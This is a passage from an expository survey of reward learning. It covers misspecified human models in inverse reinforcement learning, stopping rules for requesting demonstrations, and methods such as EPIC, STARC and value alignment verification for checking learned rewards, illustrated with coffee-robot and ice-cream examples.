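A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly identify the best policy as long as the person, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other, even if only slightly. The ice-cream buyer breaks this condition by usually taking the second-best flavour, but someone who took chocolate 51 percent of the time would satisfy it. A learner that assumes people always act optimally has no such tolerance for error.

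If the learner has to rank all policies correctly, not just find the best one, the Boltzmann assumption can be wrong only about the value of β, the person's reliability. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this error is harmless because it multiplies every reward by the same number.

The learner must also know how heavily the person discounts the future and how their actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even the slightest error in either can, in the worst case, make the learned reward almost unrelated to the true one.

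To see how, take a route with two legs. Add 950 points to the reward for the first leg and subtract 1,000 from the second. For a person whose discount factor is 0.95, the changes cancel:

950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0.

This person behaves exactly as before, but if the discount factor is 0.94, the sum is 950 − 940 = 10, and the route looks 10 points better. Two rewards that are interchangeable under one discount factor can therefore favour different routes under another, so a learner that assumes the wrong factor can learn the wrong reward. Researchers' estimates of how people discount vary widely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites extensive evidence that people don't discount at a constant rate.

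A learner can also become certain of the wrong goal if it is mistaken about how the world works. As with the coffee robot's wobblier cup, a reward can have the right average at one spill rate and a very different average at another. A learner that assumes the wrong spill rate can therefore explain its owner's behaviour perfectly with a reward that favours the wrong route, even if the cup stays the same.

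These examples rely on rather contrived rewards, with large bonuses and penalties that cancel. A learner biased toward simple rewards might never evaluate them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single awkward pair of rewards is enough to invalidate a guarantee. They suggest that ruling out such pairs in advance might help, provided the designers don't rule out the true reward as well.

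A further result, harder to dismiss as contrived, is that people who want opposite things can behave almost identically under the Boltzmann model. If β is 1, someone who values tea 0.01 points more than coffee will choose tea 50.25 percent of the time, while someone who values coffee 0.01 points more will choose tea 49.75 percent of the time. A tiny error about their behaviour is enough to reverse the learner's conclusion about which drink they prefer. This mistake is unimportant if the person hardly cares, but someone who cares a lot and chooses very badly would produce the same near-even split.

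Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a similar warning. They consider tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a dial. For any recorded demonstrations, they construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the learner expects and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. They do this by changing the person's behaviour only in a tiny window around each recorded action. In one example, a person with a certain taste is a billion times more likely to act inside that window than the learner's model predicts.

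No real person is likely to have quirks in exactly the places that the data happen to cover. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases, and prove that under one of them

average of (learned reward − true reward)² ≤ (2 / c) · D.

Here each reward is represented by the numbers that define it, and D is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions in the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between rewards. Halving the error in the model of people halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

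The condition, called *strong log-concavity*, requires roughly that making chocolate more rewarding never makes a chocolate lover more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it, and they warn that designers who wrongly rely on the bound could get a disastrous reward without knowing. Skalse and Abate also object that the theorem assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They add that it measures the numerical distance between rewards, although two rewards can be numerically close and still rank every policy in opposite orders.

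I think the two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues ask how far off a learner will be when it already knows the form of the reward and has to estimate some numbers, while Skalse and Abate ask what could happen when almost any reward is possible. The ice-cream robot fits the more optimistic account reasonably well, because its error was large. It expected a chocolate lover to take vanilla 20 percent of the time, but this one took it 70 percent.

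*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the aim of the task. Even under favourable conditions, the learned reward then works about as well in new settings as the demonstrator's mistaken version, and no number of demonstrations will improve it.

### Evidence from simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested their theory in grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. In the mazes, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about nearby rewards. The learned reward got worse as these biases grew, but small errors in the model of human behavior never led to very large errors in the reward.

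Hong and colleagues then collected landing attempts from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. People tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that modelled them as near-perfect pilots misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers shifted the learner's model of the pilots from near-perfect towards the imitation, its estimate steadily improved. This is good evidence that better models of people help. However, the learner only had to infer the position of the pad, so it could not have arrived at the strange rewards that worry Skalse and Abate.

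A learner's wrong model of a person can do more damage than the irrationality the model leaves out. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated several kinds of irrational people and compared a learner that knew how each was irrational with one that assumed they were all Boltzmann-rational. Whether the learner had the right model affected the results much more than which kind of irrationality the person had. In one maze, a short-sighted person walks to a modest reward nearby because they can't see the larger one further off. The Boltzmann learner infers that the two rewards must be worth nearly the same.

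Boltzmann rationality is an odd description of human error because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a person would have to know the exact value of every option to make mistakes in the proportions it predicts. The paper studies what a machine could learn from someone who is still learning the task. If the machine assumes only that the person's average regret eventually disappears, it can work out which action they prefer in each situation, but it can't learn anything general about how they compare the other actions.

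One response is to stop treating all human judgments as equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β between judgments, so that a reward model gives less weight to answers that probably reflect a bias. With the ice-cream robot, halving the weight of every trip would reduce the odds in favour of vanilla from 65,536 to 1 to 256 to 1. To reverse the odds, the robot would have to discount the 14 trips on which the person took the nearest tub and give full weight to the 6 on which they walked past it. It could do this only if it or its designers already suspected that distance was distorting the choices.

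Another possibility is to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reworded the question that human participants answered when comparing two pieces of behaviour. One wording encouraged them to judge each piece by how much it improved the expected result. Learners that assumed people judged this way then found a near-optimal policy more often. Another wording encouraged them to judge by regret. It helped only when there was plenty of data, and with less data it sometimes made the results worse.

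Simulated feedback can hide these difficulties. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded clips of simulated tasks. They often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar scores under the task's official reward. The paper treats this as a sign that people cared about something the official reward left out. Some of the differences may also have come from inconsistent rating. A learner should follow the differences that reflect what people care about and average out those that come from inconsistency, but it needs some assumption about people to tell them apart.

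## Can a machine judge for itself that it has learned enough?

Trinh and colleagues proposed a stopping rule under which a robot requests no more demonstrations once the probability that its regret is tolerably small reaches a threshold such as 95 percent. The true reward is unknown, so the robot estimates this probability by sampling rewards from its posterior.

### Ten guesses about a rug

Suppose the coffee robot runs three errands, each with a rug on the direct route. Going round takes 1 extra minute on the first errand, 3 on the second and 6 on the third. The robot knows that each extra minute loses its owner 1 point, but it is still learning the penalty for crossing a rug. Its best guess is 4 points, so it plans to go round on the first two errands and cross on the third.

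To check how bad this plan could be, the robot draws ten rug penalties at random from its posterior: 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 12. It assumes each in turn is the true penalty, then compares its plan with the best plan for that penalty and with tossing a coin at every rug.

| Sampled penalty | Best plan loses | Robot's plan loses | Coin tosses lose | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 0.33 |
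| 3 to 6 (seven samples) | 7 to 10 | the same | 9.5 to 14 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 17 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 10 | 16 | 23 | 0.46 |

The last column is the robot's regret divided by the regret of acting at random:

normalised regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random),

where V is the average reward that a policy earns. A score of 0 means that the plan is as good as possible, and 1 means that it is no better than chance. Trinh and colleagues normalise because doubling every reward would double the regret without changing anything the robot does, so a threshold in points would be hard to interpret.

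From lowest to highest, the ten scores are seven zeros, 0.29, 0.33 and 0.46. A robot that must be 90 percent sure uses the ninth score, 0.33. If its owner will tolerate at most 0.3, the robot requests another demonstration. Suppose that after a few more demonstrations, the ten samples are 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7. Only the 7 now gives any regret (0.18), so the ninth score is 0 and the robot stops requesting demonstrations.

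Ten samples are too few in practice, because the robot might draw ten harmless penalties. Trinh and colleagues allow for this by using a score further up the list, chosen so that it has a 95 percent chance of being at least as high as the true cut-off. With ten samples, even the highest score has only a 65 percent chance, so the robot would need at least 29 samples.

### A policy that has stopped changing

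Trinh and colleagues adapted two simpler stopping rules for comparison. Under the *convergence* rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. Under the *held-out* rule, it sets aside one in every few demonstrations, learns from the others, and stops when its policy matches the ones it set aside.

Convergence is a poor guide because a policy can stop changing when the demonstrations are repetitive. Suppose the owner demonstrates the first errand four times and goes round the rug each time. Any penalty above 1 point fits this behavior well, so the robot has no reason to change its plan, and under the convergence rule it stops learning. If the true penalty is 12, the robot will still cross the rug on the third errand and lose 6 points each time.

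A learner can also stop improving because its model is too simple. In a simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a reward model that just added up weighted features stopped improving while it still got more than 10 percent of comparisons wrong. A more flexible model kept improving. Someone watching only the simple model might have concluded there was nothing left to learn.

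Researchers still use convergence to decide when to stop fitting a reward model. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) ends each round of reward training once the training error has changed by less than 10 percent three times in a row. This rule is a sensible way to avoid overfitting a small dataset, but meeting it isn't evidence that the reward is right.

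The held-out rule at least compares the policy with something the person did, but it takes demonstrations away from training and requires an exact match even where another action would be just as good. Held-out error can also rise while the policy improves. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes a robot arm that learned to pick up a cube by copying demonstrations. Its error on held-out demonstrations rose from 0.26 to 0.30 while the arm went from failing to grasp the cube to completing the task unaided.

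### How well the regret rule worked

Trinh and colleagues tested the three rules in two simulations with discrete states (a grid maze and a driving task) and two with continuous states (a lunar landing game and a robot avoiding lava). They scored each rule by *F1*, which is 1 if the robot declares itself ready exactly when its true regret is below the threshold, and lower if the robot stops too early or too late.

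In the discrete tasks, the regret rule had an F1 score close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, and it needed at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer still, but its F1 score was much lower. In the continuous tasks, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative. It was also more accurate than both, but only its advantage over the convergence rule was statistically significant, so its main benefit over the held-out rule is that it saves people's time.

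The regret rule can work with a handful of demonstrations, far fewer than older guarantees require. For a normalised regret of 0.1 in a set of grid mazes, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 bound requires 1,624,056 demonstrations, and a later bound requires more than twice as many. Even at a threshold of 0.5, the 2004 bound requires 64,963. These bounds rely on very cautious estimates of how often the demonstrator visits each kind of state. The regret rule needs fewer demonstrations because it assumes a specific model of how the demonstrator chooses.

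The robot's judgments about whether it had learned enough stayed more than 95 percent accurate until about 30 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal. However, the rate at which it wrongly judged that it had learned enough passed 5 percent sooner, when about 20 percent were suboptimal.

Eleven people then taught a simulated robot in the maze and driving tasks, without knowing which rule it was using. Afterwards they looked at the policy the robot had learned and rated how well it matched their intent, from 1 to 5.

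| | Regret rule | Convergence | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Maze: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations in both tasks. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people preferred the regret rule's policies. The robot needed over 60 percent fewer demonstrations from these people than from the simulated teachers, perhaps because people chose informative examples while the simulation picked states at random. In the driving task, 8 percent of participants' demonstrations went against the reward functions they had written themselves.

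### What the 95 percent refers to

The robot's confidence is only as reliable as its posterior. The robot in the earlier example assumes that people take their favourite ice cream 80 percent of the time, but it is watching a chocolate lover who takes vanilla on 70 percent of trips because it is nearer the door. If the robot stops as soon as it is 95 percent sure of the favourite, it will stop when one flavour is three tubs ahead, which makes the odds 64 to 1. This takes between six and seven trips on average. The robot then calculates that it has less than a 2 percent chance of being wrong, but it wrongly settles on vanilla 93 percent of the time.

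Collecting more demonstrations before stopping would make this worse. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, so the robot can tolerate a fair number of them, but a consistent habit that the model leaves out biases every estimate in the same direction. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that their method also assumes the robot has the same features as the demonstrator. If the owner wants to avoid waking a baby and the robot has no feature for noise, none of the sampled rewards will include it. The robot can then calculate zero regret under every sample even though it wakes the baby on every trip.

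A stronger theorem doesn't remove this dependence. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the robot asks for its next demonstration where it expects to learn most about whether its policy is making serious mistakes. An earlier method asked wherever the person's next action was hardest to predict. In a maze with a "jail" that nobody could leave, the person's actions in the jail were unpredictable because all of them were equally good, so the robot asked about the jail forever and learned nothing. The new method found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

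Bajgar and colleagues prove that, until the robot is at least 1 − δ sure that its regret is below ε, some demonstration will always teach it a minimum amount. It must therefore finish eventually, and the expected number of demonstrations is at most

4h · A²(A − 1)³ · S / (δ · (1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))²),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, γ the discount factor, β the person's reliability and h a limit on the robot's initial uncertainty. For a maze with 100 squares, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both δ and ε at 0.1, this comes to about 1.5 trillion. A variant of the method reached those values of δ and ε within 50 demonstrations in a maze of that size, so the theorem is useful mainly as proof that the robot won't get stuck. It assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and that the robot knows β, so the ice-cream robot would satisfy the stopping condition and still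 buy vanilla.

### Noticing that no candidate fits

A robot could instead check whether *any* of its candidate rewards explains what the person does. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer β together with the reward. If the person looks erratic under every candidate, probably none of the candidates is right.

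Suppose, as before, the coffee robot considers only whether its owner minds it crossing the rug. Crossing is worth 5 points if the owner minds and 9 if not, and the hallway is worth 8 either way. A garden path, which takes five minutes, is worth 5 points. The owner takes the garden path because a baby is asleep in the house.

| | Chance of the garden path if β = 1 | Chance if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
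| Owner minds the rug | 4.5% | 33% |
| Owner doesn't mind the rug | 1.3% | 33% |

A robot that assumes β = 1 gives the garden path a low probability, but a higher one if the owner minds the rug. After three trips by that path, it is 98 percent sure that the owner minds the rug, even though the choice of path had nothing to do with it. After the same three trips, a robot that also considers β = 0 finds that value hundreds of times more probable than β = 1. At β = 0, the owner's predicted behaviour is the same whether or not they mind the rug, so the robot's beliefs about the rug barely change, and it can report that it doesn't understand the owner's behaviour.

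Bobu and colleagues tried this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidates depended on speed, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right candidate with high confidence. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, the robot's confidence was low for every candidate.

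In another study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. The robot compared each push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. Someone twisting the cup upright may also lower the arm slightly, but a light downward push would have lowered it more easily, so the robot infers that the person wasn't trying to change the height. This method gave lower regret than learning from every push when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and the two methods did about equally well when it had the feature.

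The method fails when a wrong candidate happens to fit. Bobu and colleagues had people start in a different position, left the arm's start and end points unchanged, and again asked them to keep the cup away from their bodies. Some of the resulting paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from them, with high confidence, that people cared about the laptop. Such coincidences become more likely as the set of candidates grows, because a flexible enough set can fit almost any single demonstration. The remedy is to collect many varied demonstrations, so that no wrong candidate fits them all. The ice-cream robot would not detect a problem, because its data closely fit a person who loves vanilla and chooses slightly unreliably.

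Low confidence can also be a false alarm. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured moving it straight down to the table and keeping it there. As a result, the robot's confidence was low after a single demonstration even though it had the right feature, and it needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the goal clearly. Low confidence doesn't show whether the robot's features or its model of people is wrong.

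When a robot can't explain a correction, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask or, in some settings, dismiss the correction and carry on. Carrying on is risky if the robot may have the wrong goal, because the correction might be its only sign that something is missing. Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot check for inexplicable orders at the start and keep obeying if it finds them.

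### Asking about the gaps

A robot may have the right features and still learn little about some of them, because people find it hard to attend to everything at once. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for such features by examining how much demonstrations vary. Someone who is careful about a laptop will pass it at a similar distance each time. If the distance varies a lot, the person either doesn't care or wasn't paying attention. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

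In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation increased the reward earned by the robot's movements by about 2 percent of the possible range. Demonstrations given without guidance, or after watching the robot's own attempt, slightly reduced the reward. Much of the benefit came from the robot's correct assumption about what people were attending to. The differences were no longer significant when the researchers had the robot make the same assumption in all three conditions. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested how well people respond to a correct diagnosis, not how often the robot makes one.

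The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot discard what it inferred about the neglected features and ask people to compare pairs of movements that differ in those features. In simulation this beat the standard way of choosing questions by 13 percent on average after five questions, and by 30.8 percent in the best case. If the robot wrongly classified a feature as neglected, it discarded good information and did worse until people's answers replaced it.

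Both methods depend on a list of features that somebody supplies, so neither can detect variation in a feature missing from the list. Low variation can also mislead. If the furniture forces every path to pass the laptop at the same distance, the robot will conclude that the person was being careful around the laptop.

### Warnings without a model of the person

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that gives guarantees without assuming anything about how people choose. Suppose people have flagged 19 failures in a robot's past behaviour, and the robot has scored how unusual each one looked. If the next failure comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 20th when added to the other 19. A warning threshold set to catch all 19 therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of catching the next one.

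Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, use this idea to identify situations that resemble ones people have flagged as unsafe. Their system could use labelled videos to detect when a drone was about to miss a gate. The method guarantees a limit on the share of failures the system misses, but only if new situations resemble the old ones and people flag the right situations.

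A system that raised the alarm constantly would also meet the guarantee. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. It warns that poor scores leave too many possibilities open, so the robot asks too often.

Language models' own statements of confidence aren't reliable either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared only in later stages.

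A model's confidence could be accurate at each step but wrong for the whole task. If each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 percent when the failures are independent, but 95 percent when they all occur in the same runs. The model's estimate for the whole task would therefore have to account for how its mistakes are related.

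## How can people check a learned reward before a machine acts on it?

A robot that judges whether it has learned enough relies on the same assumptions it learned with, so people also need their own ways to check its reward. The most common is to train a policy on the reward and watch what it does, which researchers call the *rollout method*. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this can mislead. A policy may do badly with the right reward because its training failed, or do well with a wrong one, as the coffee robot did until somebody moved the rug.

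Other checks look for such mistakes more directly:

| Check | What it needs | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the distance to the true reward | The true reward or a close stand-in | The two rewards lead to similar results in the situations that the measurement covered |
| Ask the machine test questions | A rational machine that shares the person's features | Every policy that is best by the machine's reward is also best by the person's |
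| Look inside the reward model | The network itself | The inspection found no fault, though others may remain |
| Score the reward model on a benchmark | Answers of known quality | It ranks answers like these well |
| Infer a trained model's goal from its behaviour | Samples of behaviour and an assumed form for the goal | The inferred goal explains those samples |

### Measuring the distance to a known reward

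Subtracting one reward's numbers from another's is a poor way to compare them, because scaling and potential shaping change the numbers without changing which policy is best. Gleave and colleagues' measure, *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes these harmless differences first:

1. For each move from a place s to a place s′ by an action a, replace the reward by

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S, A, S′)],

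   where S, S′ and A are places and actions drawn at random. This adds the average reward for leaving s′ and subtracts the average for leaving s, so any bonus attached to a place cancels out.
2. Choose a set of moves and calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over that set.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

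Suppose the coffee robot earns 0 for entering the kitchen, −2 for the hallway, −5 for the rug and 10 for the study. Going round still earns 8 and crossing 5. A second reward adds the shaping bonus from the earlier example, with Φ equal to 7 for the hallway and 3 for the rug. Ignoring discounting, and averaging over all 16 moves between the four places (including staying put), step 1 gives:

| Move | True reward | With the bonus | Either reward after step 1 |
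|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hallway | −2 | 5 | −2.75 |
| Hallway to study | 10 | 3 | 9.25 |
| Kitchen to rug | −5 | −2 | −5.75 |
| Rug to study | 10 | 7 | 9.25 |

The adjusted rewards are identical, so the distance is 0. A reward that leaves out the 4-point rug penalty is 0.15 from the true one, and a reward with a 40-point penalty is 0.34 away. The closer reward makes the robot cross the rug and lose 3 points a trip, while the farther one doesn't change its route, so we can't tell from the distance how much the owner will lose in a particular house. The larger distance is still informative, because in a mansion the 40-point penalty would send the robot on very long detours.

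Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on that loss:

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards, and K is larger when the chosen moves poorly cover those the robot will make. For the reward without a rug penalty and γ = 0.9, the limit is over 2,000 points, far more than the robot could possibly lose. The theorem is more useful as proof that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in environments nobody has tried, as long as the chosen moves cover what happens there.

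In a simulated maze, learned rewards within 0.07 of the true one produced policies nearly as good as training on the true reward, even after the researchers moved a wall. Rewards more than 0.5 away produced far worse policies. Gleave and colleagues also designed a bad reward that the distance measure would rate as close to the true one. It matched the true reward everywhere except near a spot behind the wall, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Its measured distance was only 0.017 over random moves and almost zero over an expert's moves, because neither set of moves often went near the spot. A policy trained on this reward did about as badly as any in the experiment. Mixing random and expert moves raised the distance to 0.40. Any test that only observes a reward's outputs, including the rollout method, can likewise miss errors in situations it rarely samples.

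### Impossible moves and worst cases

EPIC's random draws include moves that can't happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. Gleave and colleagues include them deliberately, since a move that is impossible in training may become possible later. But a reward model hasn't been trained on such moves, so its scores for them may be meaningless.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed *DARD* (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance). It uses a model of the environment to sample states that the robot could roughly reach next, then calculates a correlation as EPIC does. In a simulated robot-arm task, EPIC measured a distance from the true reward of 0.165 for a reward learned from comparisons and 0.182 for one learned from numerical scores. This was the wrong order, since the policies trained on these rewards earned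 33 and 82 points respectively. DARD ordered them correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050. It works less well where neighbouring moves all have similar rewards, because noise in the reward model then outweighs the real differences, and it assumes that the environment won't change much.

Neither measure allows for another harmless difference, in how a reward is divided among an action's possible results. Skalse and colleagues designed *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) to remove this as well, and to give a better guarantee about the worst case. One version first replaces each reward by

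c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ · V(S′)],

where S′ is now a possible result of taking action a in s, and V is the long-run reward that some fixed policy would earn from each place. Averaging over S′ removes the division among results, and the V terms remove shaping. The method then rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures the ordinary distance between them.

Suppose the worst policy is worth 0 to a person and the best is worth 100. If the STARC distance is d, a person who switches to any policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward loses at most 100 · U · d points, where U is a constant for that environment. At least one such switch loses 100 · L · d points or more, where L is another constant. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC has no comparable guarantee, because its limit on the loss depends on the size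 of individual rewards. These can be huge but cancel out, leaving little difference in value between the best and worst policies. The person could then lose most of that difference even if the EPIC distance is small.

In 49,152 comparisons between rewards in small random environments, the distances measured by EPIC and DARD had correlations with regret of 0.778 and 0.782, while a STARC measure of the same form reached 0.856. In a continuous robot-arm task, however, sampling noise produced an estimated distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, although the estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that calculating the value function V can take about as much computing as training a policy, which these measures were meant to avoid.

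The choice between EPIC and STARC depends partly on whether the machine's environment might change. With the coffee robot's original cup, the reward that favoured spills has a STARC distance of zero from the true reward, because both rank all policies in the same order, but the distance is no longer zero with the wobblier cup. Someone using STARC therefore has to know which cup the robot will carry, whereas EPIC gives a nonzero distance with either cup.

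All three measures compare the learned reward with a true reward, and designers who could write down the true reward would have little need to learn one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends such measures for datasets that come with the true reward. When the true reward isn't available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and placing more trust in those that agree. This could catch mistakes peculiar to one method, but models that share a wrong assumption could still agree on the wrong reward. For example, reward models that all assumed people take their favourite ice cream 80 percent of the time would agree that vanilla was the favourite, even if that assumption were false.

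Even with a reference, a smaller distance may not mean a better policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined methods that improve a reward over repeated rounds. The rewards' EPIC distance from a reference had almost no correlation with the trained policies' scores (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another), and the policies improved without the rewards getting closer to the reference. However, the comparison used only the moves of a competent policy, the kind of narrow sample that Gleave and colleagues advise against.

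### A driving test for robots

An examiner doesn't need to know everything a learner driver thinks in order to decide whether they can drive. Brown and colleagues wanted a similarly short test for robots, which they call *value alignment verification*. They define a robot's policy π′ as *ε-value aligned* with a person whose reward is R if, from every state s,

V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε.

V* is the most reward the person could get from a given state, and V^π′ is what the robot's policy would get them from there. The regret, V* − V^π′, must be at most ε wherever the robot starts, so a robot that does well from the kitchen but badly from the attic fails.

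For exact alignment, ε is zero. A robot with reward R′ then passes if R′ belongs to the *aligned reward set*:

{R′ : every policy that is best under R′ is also best under R}.

The aligned set excludes some rewards in the consistent reward set, such as those that make crossing the rug exactly as good as the owner's detour. For the coffee robot, the aligned set contains only rewards that make the rug penalty larger than the time penalty. In this house, the owner could check whether the robot's reward meets that condition with a single question, by asking whether the robot would rather go around the rug or cross it.

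Longer tests work in the same way. If the robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, then each pair of a best action a and a worse action b in the same state gives an inequality,

w′ · (Φ_a − Φ_b) > 0,

where w′ is the robot's list of weights and Φ is the total of each feature that would follow from the action. A robot that satisfies every inequality is aligned. Many of the inequalities repeat each other, so the tester can leave most of them out.

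Brown and colleagues prove that such a test can establish exact alignment if the robot shares the person's features and is *rational*, meaning that it always chooses a best action under some reward. The tester could ask for the robot's weights, its rewards in particular states, the long-run values it assigns to states and actions, or its preferences between courses of action. With k features, the tester needs at most k questions about rewards.

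In one example, a robot on a small island earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 on each ordinary square and 50 in the water. Two comparisons are enough to test any robot covered by the theorem. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering, and the other that it prefers walking on ordinary squares to entering the water.

When people can't write down their own reward, a program can ask for their preferences and build a test for robots from the answers. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the person had answered. A pilot study with real people's answers reached 72 percent accuracy, which is well short of proof. A mistake in the preferences used to build the test would also affect the result for every robot that took it.

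A few answers can stand for all of a robot's behaviour only if we assume the robot is rational. Without that assumption, no finite number of observed actions can prove exact alignment, because the robot may act partly at random. A robot that crosses the rug on one trip in a hundred has about a 60 percent chance of passing 50 spot checks. Brown and colleagues therefore also tried rules of thumb for choosing where to observe a robot. One rule, to observe it along the routes that would teach a learner most about the person's reward, was nearly always right on random grids.

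A tester who can build environments can verify a rational robot's ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and the same reward for each state by observing its whole policy in two specially designed ones. In environments like these, the tester can distinguish rewards that would look the same in an ordinary house, such as a penalty for stains on a rug and a penalty for noise in the room where the rug lies.

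This is hard to apply to a chatbot. Nobody has a list of features that a chatbot is known to share with its users. The theorem also assumes that the robot's answers reflect the reward it acts on, but a chatbot's stated preferences may not match what it does.

### Looking inside the reward model

People can inspect the network itself instead of relying on the machine's answers. Michaud, Gleave and Russell argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) that a reward may be easier to understand than the policy trained on it. Similarly, a passenger who knows the driver is heading to the airport can predict where the trip will end without knowing which turns the driver will take.

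Two tools can help people check a learned reward. A *saliency map* shows which parts of an image most affect the reward model's score when they change slightly. *Counterfactual inputs* are altered images used to test a guess about why those parts affect the score. In one experiment, a simulated agent earned 1 point for reaching a coloured block, which was in the top left or bottom right corner. The reward model received an image from before each move and another from after it. The saliency map showed that the first image had little effect on the score, although the model needed that image to determine where the block had been.

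Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to give a point when no block was visible, because an agent standing on the block hides it. They tested this by editing the images. The score was close to 1 when they removed the block, close to 0 when there were two blocks and the agent stood on one of them, and negative when there were many blocks.

This rule, which gives a higher score when fewer blocks are in view, is plainly wrong. But an agent trained with it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new version of the environment with two blocks, because covering a block still raised the score. The rule would fail badly if the environment contained something that destroyed blocks, because the agent would score highest by destroying them.

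Saliency maps showed that a reward model for the video game Seaquest relied mainly on the score display. A similar model for Breakout, where the display changes one step too late to help, relied on the ball. Removing the display made the Seaquest model's output much noisier, yet a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the display was present. Saliency maps can reveal what a reward model depends on, but not whether this will matter to the policy. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security. Their reward models were trained on the games' true scores, so models trained on inconsistent human judgments might contain stranger rules.

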